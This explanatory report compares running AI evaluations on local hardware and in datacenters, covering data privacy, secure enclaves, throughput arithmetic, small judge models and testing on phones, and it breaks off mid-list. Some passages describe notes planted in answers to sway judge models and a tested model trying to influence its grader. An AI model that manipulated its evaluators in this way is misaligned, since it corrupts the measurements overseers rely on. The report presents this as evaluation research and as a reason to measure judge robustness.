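# Where AI Evaluation Can Run: Local Hardware and Datacenter Compute

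## What an evaluation needs and where its parts can sit

An AI evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations before releasing a model, organizations run them before buying one, and governments run them to find out whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. Evaluation results are part of assurance when they let people other than the developer rely on a claim about a system. An evaluation needs computing hardware, and whoever controls that hardware can usually read what passes through it.

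Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a language model can summarize its patients' records without inventing a diagnosis. It has the records and some servers, and it can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone with enough hardware can run. It can then run the whole test on its own servers, provided a model that fits on them is good enough for its purposes. A phone maker owns its model, but the text it most wants to test on is in its customers' messages. It can send the model to the phones, but it cannot then see how the model did, except by collecting statistics blurred with deliberate noise (differential privacy). A government institute may have secret questions about pathogens, simulated company networks for a model to attack and plenty of machines, but not the model. The most capable models, called frontier models, mostly run on their developers' servers,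 where outsiders can send inputs and read outputs.

On-device testing runs on a user's own phone or laptop. On-premises testing runs on servers that the data holder or the tester controls. "Local" testing covers both, as opposed to testing in a model company's or cloud provider's datacenter.

### The four parts

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) merged 923,158 records from 30 benchmarks (standard sets of tests) into one database, which required a common vocabulary. In that vocabulary, an agent is a model joined to a scaffold, the software that turns the model's text into actions. The agent works through a task in many steps inside an environment, such as a database or a body of code. A task pairs an instruction with a starting state of that environment. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout, and one or more verifiers score it.

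Where a test can run depends on four parts: the model under test, the test material, the environment and the scoring. A plain quiz needs little or no environment. Scoring may use a short program, a comparison with a known answer, a person, or a judge model, which is a second model that grades the first one's work. Judge models can make scoring a large computing job. One legal benchmark in the database has 1,000 tasks and 60,187 verifiers, or about 60 per task, all of which need a judge model.

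The parts of an evaluation can run in different places. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, keeps its environment in the memory of a single machine, with a fixed set of messages and no live mail provider, but its model and judge run on outside hosted services. A firm that loaded its own mail into such a test would be sending that mail to two outside companies. If it used a model it hosted itself, it could run the benchmark's 258 coded checks without sending any mail outside the firm. The other 211 scoring rubrics need a judge, so the firm would have to host a judge as well.

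*FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can set up the servers that software runs on, has nearly the opposite needs. Each attempt gets its own isolated set of containers (sealed-off software compartments), and the main run on server tasks used 12 small clusters. Scoring takes little compute because programs do all of it. The designers deliberately left out a judge model because it could treat text in an agent's submission as grading instructions. Leaving it out also removes one outside party from the test.

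### The three secrets

Somebody may want to protect users' data, the model's weights, or the evaluator's unpublished test questions. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) analysed how protecting the weights conflicts with protecting the test questions. P is what a party wants to keep private, R is what it requires from the other side, and the subscripts M and E refer to the model owner and the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> are both nonempty, meaning that each side needs something the other wants to keep private.

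Owners want to protect their models' weights because they cost tens of millions of dollars to produce and a thief could run them without safeguards. Evaluators want to protect their test questions because any that reach the developer may end up in training data, and the next model's score will then partly reflect memory. Questions about weapons or network attacks are also dangerous in themselves. Evaluators usually send every question through the developer's application programming interface (API), the channel through which outside software reaches the model, where the developer can log it. Some developers promise to retain nothing, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify the promise. Because of this risk, ARC-AGI's creators keep a separate "semi-private" set of the benchmark's puzzles for models behind such interfaces and hold back the fully private ones.

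A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It is meant to let two parties compute together without showing each other anything. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, and the enclave also protects data "in use", as the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, puts it. The processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*.

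Before a hospital releases records to a remote machine, it needs to know which program will receive them, and encryption alone does not show this. The machine's hardware therefore produces an attestation, a signed measurement of exactly which software it loaded, whose signature can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. The hospital compares this measurement with that of the program it has reviewed and releases the records only if the two match. Someone still has to read the code, because a match does not show that the program is harmless, and everyone has to trust the manufacturer.

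The slowdown from confidential computing now seems small. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. It reduced throughput by about 1 to 3 percent when they configured the software well, compared with 30 to 40 percent with stock software. They work at Confidential.ai, which probably has an interest in a low figure, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also reports an overhead of under 7 percent on an earlier chip for a model with 8 billion parameters.

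Security is the weaker point, and Asad and Grunseid took it as given. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes how Nvidia's H100 chip protects traffic between the main processor and the graphics processor (GPU) but leaves the GPU's own memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted. The next generation encrypts both. According to the survey, enclaves are not designed to be secure against someone with physical access to the machine, so a user still has to trust the building and its staff. This contradicts a custody company's claim, repeated in RAND's guide, that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access.

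The table shows what each arrangement exposes, and to whom.

| Arrangement | Users' data | Model weights | Unpublished test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through the developer's API | Developer can read whatever the tester sends | Stay with the developer | Developer can read them |
| Closed weights handed to the evaluator | Stay with the evaluator | Evaluator can copy them | Stay with the evaluator |
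| Open-weight model on the data holder's own servers | Stay in the building | Already public | Stay in the building if the data holder wrote them |
| Model on a user's phone | Stay on the phone unless software reports back | Phone's owner may be able to extract them | Phone's owner may be able to read them |
| Rented cloud server without an enclave | Cloud operator can read them | Cloud operator can read them | Cloud operator can read them |
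| Enclave in a cloud | Hidden, if the hardware holds and the approved program leaks nothing | Hidden on the same conditions | Hidden on the same conditions |

### Compute and access

A tester may be unable to run a test because they lack computing power or because they lack permission. These problems need different remedies, though discussions of evaluation often treat them as one. An institute could buy enough GPUs to run a closed model and still be unable to test it on them, because the developer has not handed over the weights.

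An outside evaluator can get some degree of access to the model where it is already hosted. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the right to retrain the model for a test. Time is also limited. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only black-box access, and the developer decides how much access to give.

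The two shortages interact. An evaluator who sees only the words a model produces must ask the same question many times to learn how often it answers correctly. Bucknall and colleagues point out that next-word probabilities make much of that repetition unnecessary, so better access reduces the compute needed.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that hardware is often not the obstacle. It examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. One study tested models on fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. It ran on a single consumer-grade GPU, yet African institutions neither designed the evaluation nor carried out the analysis. In the joint exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing but has no documented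 run of its own, and neither does Canada, a rich country. Across the African projects, teams that designed a test but did not control the computing or the model access never got beyond partial independence. Adan and colleagues concede that this finding follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test, but the ultrasound case does not depend on that definition.

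### Memory, speed and batching

Compute does set hard limits, and a reader can work them out with a pencil. The first is memory:

memory for the weights ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Models commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Quantization stores parameters in fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, the same model needs about 4 GB, and a model with 120 billion parameters needs about 60 GB. Both fit on a laptop with Apple's M5 Max chip, which supports up to 128 GB of memory (Apple, 2026). A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 GB at 4 bits. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, note reports that the largest current models approach or exceed a trillion parameters, though their developers do not publish the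 figures.

Speed depends on how fast the chip can read its memory. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the weights again. For a single stream of text, therefore:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A machine that reads 546 GB per second can generate at most about 136 tokens a second with a 4 GB model. For an M5 Max laptop, which reads 614 GB per second, the limit is about 154. Patel and Singh put it at 19 for a flagship phone and 838 for Nvidia's H100. Answering 1,000 questions at 1,000 tokens each would therefore take the laptop at least 1.8 hours and the phone more than 14, not counting the time to run any judge model.

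A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so it needs memory for all of them but reads far fewer per token. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion for each token. At 4 bits it occupies about 23 GB and can run at around 95 tokens a second at most on the M5 Max, compared with 26 for an ordinary model of that size.

These are ceilings, and expensive chips fall further below them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs, one request at a time. In the main comparison, the cheaper L4 reached about 81 percent of its ceiling and the H100 only 27 percent, in part because the H100 is idle much of the time until the host computer launches the next small operation. The H100 had eleven times the L4's bandwidth but was only about four times as fast. Quantization also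 gave less speedup than expected unless the software suited the chip. On the L4, going from 16 bits to 4 should have made each token almost four times faster, but one common method cut the time per token only from 62 milliseconds to 59, while another cut it to 17.

For a single conversation, a datacenter's advantage is smaller than you would expect from its hardware. Batching restores the advantage, because a chip that handles many requests together reads the weights once to produce a token for every request. The saving is limited because each request also has a cache, a working memory of its own text so far, which the chip must read separately. For Llama 3 8B, that cache takes about 0.54 GB at 4,000 tokens of text. An H100 serving one such request from 4-bit weights can produce at most about 740 tokens a second. With 32 requests, it must read about 21 GB per step instead of 4.5 GB, but each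 step yields 32 tokens, so the maximum rises to about 5,000 tokens a second in total.

A laptop can also run questions in batches, and an evaluator with 1,000 independent questions has enough to fill them, but a laptop runs out of memory sooner than a datacenter. An agent that accumulates tool outputs can reach 128,000 tokens, at which point the cache for one rollout takes up about 17 GB. A laptop with 128 GB of memory could hold at most seven such caches. A datacenter can spread hundreds of rollouts over many chips, and its other customers' requests keep the batches full when one evaluator has little to send.

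### The two positions

Advocates of local testing can argue that only it protects private data and the tester's independence. A hospital that sends patient records to a developer for a test has disclosed them. An evaluator that works through the developer's interface reveals its questions to the developer, which can also change the model or end access. Depending on the developer for access gives the evaluator a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. An evaluator that runs an open-weight model on its own machine can repeat the test next year on the same weights and publish what it likes. Local testing does not always require much hardware. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group that Adan and colleagues rate among the most independent in their sample, used about 20 GPU-hours for its main study.

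The first argument for evaluating in datacenters is that the models that matter most run there. Patel and Singh expect frontier-scale models to remain "a datacenter workload for the foreseeable future", and a good result on a small model is weak evidence about a large one. Tests for dangerous capabilities need long rollouts, realistic environments and many repetitions, which are so expensive that Krsteski and colleagues built their database partly so that others would not have to pay to repeat the same runs. A test that is too small can also do harm by missing a dangerous ability and giving false reassurance. On this view, evaluators should address privacy by building better protection into datacenters, such as enclaves, rather than by moving to hardware that cannot hold the model.

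The positions conflict most sharply over a hospital that wants to use a closed frontier model on its own patients. It can test a smaller model privately on its own hardware, or test the model it wants to use in someone else's datacenter. How much it loses by testing the smaller model depends on how good smaller models have become.

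## How well laptop-sized models answer and judge

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran more than 20 local models on about a million questions for *Intelligence per Watt*, the largest study of how well small models answer what people ask chatbots. In the latest revision, they conclude that such models can handle 88.7 percent of the questions. The team works at Stanford University and Together AI, a cloud company. If the figure held for a hospital's questions, the hospital would lose little by testing and using a model on its own machines.

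In the study, a local model has at most 20 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for each token. The strongest one, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, qualifies because it is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The team ran it on an Apple desktop with an M4 Max chip and 128 GB of memory, more memory than most laptops have.

### A million questions

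Half of the questions came from WildChat, a collection of prompts that people typed into ChatGPT. Nearly all the rest came from NaturalReasoning, a set of mostly scientific and mathematical questions with reference answers. Two exams, MMLU Pro (12,000 questions) and SuperGPQA (26,500), added more. Chat prompts have no right answer, so a judge model compared each local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The team counted a win or a tie as a success.

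On average over the four sets, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 49.6 percent of the questions and GPT-OSS-120B, the best single local model, on 71.4 percent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues get 88.7 percent by crediting the group with a question if any of its models got it right. A user could match that only with a perfect router, a program that picks a model for each question before seeing any answers.

Lucky guesses also raise the share of questions that at least one model in a pool answers correctly. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, so if 20 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88 percent, of the questions. Luck adds much less than this to the real figure because real models can answer many questions without guessing and tend to make the same mistakes.

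The pooled local models beat the cloud on three of the four sets. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute this to having more than 20 local models to choose from and only three closed ones. The comparison is even more lopsided than that, because the cloud figure on those three sets is the score of the best single closed model. The table compares individual models, in percent.

| Model | WildChat (wins and ties) | NaturalReasoning | MMLU Pro | SuperGPQA |
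|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (local) | 89.2 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (local) | 77.3 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-14B (local) | 48.9 | 60.0 | 75.6 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 81.9 | 82.9 | 86.5 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 89.5 | 77.9 | 87.4 | 66.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 88.1 | 76.9 | 86.4 | 60.1 |

GPT-OSS-120B matches the best closed model on chat but trails it by 9 to 11 points on the exams and by 18 on NaturalReasoning. The chat scores deserve little weight because they rank GPT-OSS-120B above GPT-5, which few people would accept, and because almost half of the chat prompts concern arts, entertainment and media. It is also unclear which model judged the replies, since one appendix names GPT-4o and another names Qwen3-235B. If Qwen3-235B was the judge, it graded its own replies against those of its rivals.

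The study's reasoning results are also inconsistent. In the main results, the pooled local models solve 88.3 percent of NaturalReasoning, but an appendix table gives 63.0 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the 67.3 percent that GPT-OSS-20B reached alone. Averaging the 63.0 percent with the same table's 98.4 percent for chat gives 80.7 percent, the share used in the study's simulation of routing among four small models. So about 80 percent is a safer figure for a perfect router, and about 70 percent for a user with one good model. On healthcare practice questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 78.8 percent on MMLU Pro and 48.0 percent on SuperGPQA, but these are exam questions, which are very different from patient records.

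Quantization lowers accuracy a little further. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduced Qwen3-14B's score on SuperGPQA from 54.5 to 49.0 percent. That was still slightly higher than the score of Qwen3-4B at 16 bits (48.5 percent), which needs about as much memory, so a larger, more compressed model is usually the better choice for a fixed amount of memory.

Whatever the exact level, local models have improved quickly. The best local model of 2023, Mixtral 8×7B, succeeded on 23.2 percent of the questions, compared with 48.7 percent for the best of 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, and 71.3 percent for the best of 2025, GPT-OSS-120B. However, this comparison uses only one model per year, and Llama 3.1 8B is far smaller than GPT-OSS-120B, so part of the last increase comes from size.

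### Watts, joules and routing

Saad-Falcon and colleagues judge a model and a chip together, by what they get right for the electricity they use:

accuracy per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power

accuracy per joule = average accuracy ÷ average energy per question, where energy = power × time

Accuracy per watt rose by a factor of 5.3 from 2023 to 2025, from 0.00079 to 0.00418. Higher accuracy accounts for a factor of 3.1. The remaining factor of 1.7 comes from lower power draw, which fell from about 293 watts on an older Nvidia workstation card to about 171 watts on the Apple chip.

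Performance per watt and performance per joule can rank the same machines in opposite order, as a small test of agents in the appendix shows. The team ran open-weight models on the M4 Max and on a server with eight Nvidia H100s, using 80 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, in which an assistant uses tools to find information. On Terminal-Bench, the M4 Max running MiniMax-M2.5 drew 295 watts and averaged 22.3 seconds per task, while the server drew 1,151 watts and averaged 2.0 seconds. The M4 Max therefore did 3.7 times better per watt, and the server did 3.0 times better per joule. Performance per joule is the more useful measure for an evaluator who pays for electricity, since power draw matters mainly when a device overheats.

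MiniMax-M2.5 completed 37.5 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks on the Apple machine and 39.7 percent on the server. On GAIA, it scored 14.2 and 16.4 percent. The Terminal-Bench difference is about two tasks, well within the margin of error, so compressing the model to fit the Apple machine seems to have done little harm. But the test compares each model with itself on different hardware, so it doesn't measure how far a local agent trails a closed frontier one. Even on the server, the models failed most of the tasks.

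On single questions, the study finds local chips at least 1.4 times less efficient per watt than cloud chips running the same model. That ratio is uncertain because it reflects a power draw of about 353 watts for the M4 Max against 253 for Nvidia's B200, and elsewhere the study puts the same Apple chip at 240 watts with a 4-bit model, which would make it slightly more efficient than the B200. The B200's lead per joule, 1.6 to 2.3 times, is more reliable because the B200 also finishes sooner. When the B200 handled 64 requests at once, its accuracy per joule rose by a factor of 11 to 20. For Qwen3-8B, this put it about 28 times ahead of the M4 Max answering one question at a time, but the study did not test batching on local chips.

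The 60 to 80 percent savings come from a simulated day with 80.2 million questions. A router sends each question to one of four small models on an M4 Max or to Qwen3-235B on a cloud GPU that works in batches of 16. Compared with sending everything to Qwen3-235B, a perfect router saves 80.4 percent of the energy and 73.8 percent of the cost. A router that is right 80 percent of the time saves 64.3 and 59.0 percent, almost exactly 80 percent of what the perfect router saves, because the simulation assumes that every misrouted question goes to the large model. Under that assumption, a routing mistake wastes energy but never produces a wrong answer. A real router will sometimes send a question to a small model that answers it incorrectly, and nobody will notice the error.

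Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that most of the saving comes from using smaller models. Those models could also run in the cloud, where the paper's figures show they would use less energy. The case for local hardware then has to rest on privacy, which a router weakens by sending hard questions to the cloud. A hospital using such a router would send out the records of its most complicated patients.

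### The limit on weak judges

An evaluator who keeps the data on site must also score the answers there. People can do this, but they are slow and expensive. Evaluators usually hope to reduce the human work by having a local judge model score everything and correcting its bias with a few human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that this reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores.

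Let *s* be an answer's true score, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and let *j* be the judge's score. Humans label *n* answers. The judge scores those and a much larger number, *N*, of others. The corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is

(average of *j* over the *N* answers) + (average of *s* − *j* over the *n* labelled answers)

The judge's average is cheap and precise, but it may be biased. The correction removes the bias, and it is only as precise as a small sample allows. If the judge tracks the truth closely, *s* − *j* hardly varies and a few labels are enough. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can beat a suitably weighted version of this estimate, and that it makes *n* labels worth at most

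*n* ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between *s* and *j*. They then prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model is right. The labels are then worth at most 2*n*.

To see why, suppose that a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. A judge that is no more accurate makes at least 100 mistakes of its own. At best, it makes exactly 100 and they are all false alarms, so it flags all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones. Only half of its flags are then correct. Here ρ² is 0.44, so 556 human labels give as precise an estimate with the judge as 1,000 would without it. A more typical judge might flag 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. Although it agrees with the truth 87 percent of the time, ρ² is only 0.18 and the evaluator still needs 824 labels. Without any correction, the estimate of the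 model's accuracy from this judge would be 85 percent instead of 90.

The theorem's limit applies only under certain conditions, which an evaluator can sometimes avoid. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit rises from two to four. Checking an answer may also be much easier than producing it, and then a weak model can judge accurately. The proof assumes that humans label a random sample, and better sampling may help a little. It also assumes yes-or-no verdicts. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove the same limit for the standard estimate but not for every possible method.

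In the experiments, the gain was below two in almost every case, and often well below. With yes-or-no verdicts, the exception was a leading model judging the far weaker Llama 2 7B. A judge that agrees with the truth 85 percent of the time can also, in the worst case, rank two models in the wrong order even when their true scores differ by almost 30 points.

The theorem's limit applies on any hardware. Even a datacenter reaches it when scoring the best existing model, because no better judge is available. Small judges reach it with much weaker models. A hospital that scores a 14-billion-parameter model with GPT-OSS-120B may well have a judge better than the model under test, but a hospital that scores a frontier model with a laptop judge almost certainly does not, unless the judging is easy.

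Identifying the best few models out of many may take less work than measuring each one. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a cheap Llama judge found half of the true top models within a fixed number of comparisons. When the experimenters modelled its bias and chose the comparisons more carefully, it found 82 percent. For a given success rate, this approach cost less than using a frontier judge.

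### Small judges in practice

On hard questions of correctness, a small judge that answers quickly is not much better than chance. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested judges on JudgeBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers and random guessing is right half the time. Kev-4B, which ran on a laptop, is a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Qwen3.5-4B is an ordinary language model of the same size. The table's last column gives the share of correct verdicts, on JudgeBench and one other test, that flipped when the wrong answer included a note addressed to the evaluator.

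| Judge | JudgeBench accuracy | With a reference answer | Verdicts flipped by a planted note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 88.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.6% | – | 77.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning first | 84.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 84.4% | – | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning first | 93.1% | – | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning first | 94.7% | – | 0.4% |

Much of the gap comes from thinking time. When the 4-billion-parameter model could reason before answering, it matched GPT-5.6 answering immediately. It took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a shared laptop GPU, so a thousand verdicts would take about 32 hours, compared with 12 minutes for Kev-4B. An evaluator who can leave a machine running over a weekend can therefore use the slower model, which is the better judge.

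A reference answer helps about as much, because the judge then only has to compare the model's answer with it. GPT-5.6 wrote the references in Subramanian's test, but an evaluator who did the same would send the private questions to OpenAI. The data holder's own experts could write them instead. Each question needs only one reference, however many models are tested, so writing references is far less work than grading every answer.

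The most encouraging result for small judges also depends on reference answers. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 16 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters the right answer along with each answer to be graded. The best, Phi-4, reached 89.55 percent accuracy, and Qwen3-4B was less than two points behind. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the two models being graded got 95 and 82 percent right, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right about 89 percent of the time. A program that compared final answers supplied the correct verdicts used to score the judges, and a judge is unnecessary where such a program works.

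The results were much weaker for open-ended work, which is what judges are for. Laddha and colleagues asked the same models to rate conversations and compared their ratings with those of two much larger models. Phi-4 fell to ninth place with a rank correlation of 0.21, and the best judge reached 0.57. Specialised judges do not necessarily do better. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), none of the specialised judge models could handle criteria they had not been built for.

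The order of the answers also affects the smallest models' verdicts. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), two Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 and 2 billion parameters picked whichever answer came second about 80 percent of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict 32 percent of the time when the answers swapped places, compared with 12 to 15 percent for the much stronger MiniMax models. Running every comparison in both orders exposes the problem but doubles the computing.

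*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that accuracy rose steadily as models in one family grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested how stable a judge's verdicts are when its instructions are reworded and found no consistent gain between 8 and 32 billion parameters, though several of the smaller models' results were too noisy to interpret.

A panel of small judges mostly fails to correct individual judges' errors because the judges make the same mistakes. Going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 46.3 to 48.2 percent. Stronger and more varied panels also gain little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families was equivalent to about two independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

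Human labels remain the fallback, but weak judges require many more of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for how many labelled examples are needed before correcting a judge's scores reliably helps. The number is proportional to 2*q* ÷ (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the judge's accuracy, assumed to be the same on right and wrong answers. It rises about tenfold when *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

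People can also review only the cases where the judge is unsure. Subramanian tested a similar approach with two hosted decision models, sending their least confident verdicts to Claude Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, a test of instruction-following, sending 17 percent of the items was enough to match Opus alone. On JudgeBench, sending 41 percent still left the score about three points below Opus alone. A hospital could send such cases to a doctor instead of a cloud model. Kev-4B would suit this less well because its confidence predicts its mistakes less reliably.

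The planted notes are a serious problem for anyone testing a model that may try to influence its grader. Some hosted decision models resisted the notes about as well as Opus, while others were swayed by them in up to 49 percent of cases, so small size alone does not explain the weakness. Subramanian recommends measuring this weakness in each judge before using it.

Small models do much better when the question is narrow and fixed. Safety classifiers decide whether a prompt or reply is harmful, and their makers score them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged). The smaller model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged 90.9 on harmful prompts, while the best of eight open rivals, which had up to 27 billion parameters, averaged 87.0. In *Exstill* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter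 classifier beat the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 by 13 to 15 points in English. *GLiGuard* (2026) came within two points of the best model on prompts, although it is 10 to 40 times smaller than its rivals. The largest model in that comparison did worse than several smaller ones.

The developers ran all of these tests themselves and compared their models with other open classifiers, not frontier models. Evaluators also care more about replies than prompts, and replies seem to be harder to judge. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which grades replies, averaged 83.3 and missed harmful content more often than it raised false alarms. In a safety test, missing harmful content makes the tested model look safer than it is.

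### How far behind the frontier

Most of the closed models in the Stanford study date from 2025, and both open and closed models have improved since. *Open-weight models*, by the AI research organization Epoch AI, reports that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, from January to May 2026. The gap was slightly smaller in October 2025, when Epoch AI measured three months and about 7 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

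Those figures cover open-weight models of any size, including ones that need a rack of servers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It added that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

Results on private benchmarks support that suspicion. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on the public ones but by 8 to 10 months on the private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Developers cannot train on a hospital's own records either, so the longer lag is probably the better guide for a hospital.

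A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so an institute that needs to know what Claude Fable 5 can do cannot test GLM-5.2 instead. But a hospital content with GPT-5.4 in the spring could have had an open-weight model about as good by the summer, if it had the servers.

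## Testing AI features on phones without reading users' data

Many phones now run small AI models, for example to summarize a recording or to warn about a sensitive picture in a message. A developer can test these features in its laboratory, but the results may not hold for its customers. The model on the phone is usually a compressed copy of the one the developer trained, and it may run on chips the developer has never tried. It also processes conversations and pictures the developer never sees.

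### The model that reaches the phone

Two files with the same weights and the same "4-bit" label can perform very differently. In *Mobile AI Factory*, Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) prepared models for llama.cpp and MNN, two engines (programs that run a model on a phone), and had each model sort users' requests into 151 categories. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.538 out of 1 in the llama.cpp format and 0.351 in MNN's default format. It scored 0.557 in a more careful 4-bit format for MNN, so the conversion method caused the loss, not the number of bits. Models the team had already trained for the task lost less, between 0.01 and 0.11.

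Li and colleagues also tried 364 combinations of AI model, precision, engine and processor on four Android phones, and 76 did not run. Model size explains 35 of these failures. Most of the others were crashes, memory problems and gaps in driver support that a specification sheet would not show. Developers can find such faults without anyone's private data by buying phones and testing on them. But Facebook's app runs on more than ten thousand phone and tablet models, far more than most laboratories could test.

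The same network gives slightly different results on different chips. *MLVC* (2026), a paper on a video codec, ran the same small network on Apple, Intel and Qualcomm devices and found that no two graphics or neural processors produced identical outputs. Such differences usually don't change a language model's answer, but they can when two possible next words are almost equally likely.

Average scores can hide the effects of quantization because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 tests of social bias. On one test, 21 percent of the answers switched between biased and unbiased in cases where the overall bias score had not changed significantly. A judge model scored that test, which makes the figure less certain, but 13 to 14 percent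 of answers also switched on two multiple-choice tests that need no judge. The 4-bit models changed four to six times as many answers as the 8-bit ones. Bias rose by up to 18.6 percent for some social groups and fell by up to 14.1 percent for others.

Quantized models can also refuse fewer harmful requests even when the quality of their text holds up. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format, with models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original model's or improved, but refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, about the size that suits a phone. Seven of the nine cases involved AWQ or GPTQ, two widely used 4-bit methods, and none involved llama.cpp's 4-bit format. A judge model labeled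 the refusals. A stronger judge model agreed with it on 90 percent of the items and confirmed all nine cases, but no human checked the labels.

Other researchers found smaller effects. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), the quantization methods AWQ and GPTQ changed a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's rate of safe answers by less than one point, and AWQ lowered the rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 2.6 points. But a third method, SmoothQuant, made nearly all of Gemma's output invalid. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues found in *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) that 4-bit quantization flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers to questions about pictures. The damage seems to depend heavily on the model and the method, so a developer has to run its safety tests on the exact file it ships.

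### Counting topics in Recorder

Laboratory tests cannot tell a developer what people actually do with a feature. A translation model may struggle with new slang in one region, or people may ignore suggested replies because they are correct but socially awkward. Google faces this problem with Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarizes speech. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe how Google learns what people record without anyone reading the transcripts. A white paper by Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, gives the details:

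1. The phone selects transcripts only if its owner has turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting.
2. It fetches an encryption key from a key service, which runs in a secure enclave on Google's servers, and checks that the service's code appears in a public log.
3. It encrypts the transcript, attaches an access policy and uploads both. The policy lists the programs that may process the transcript and the privacy settings they must use.
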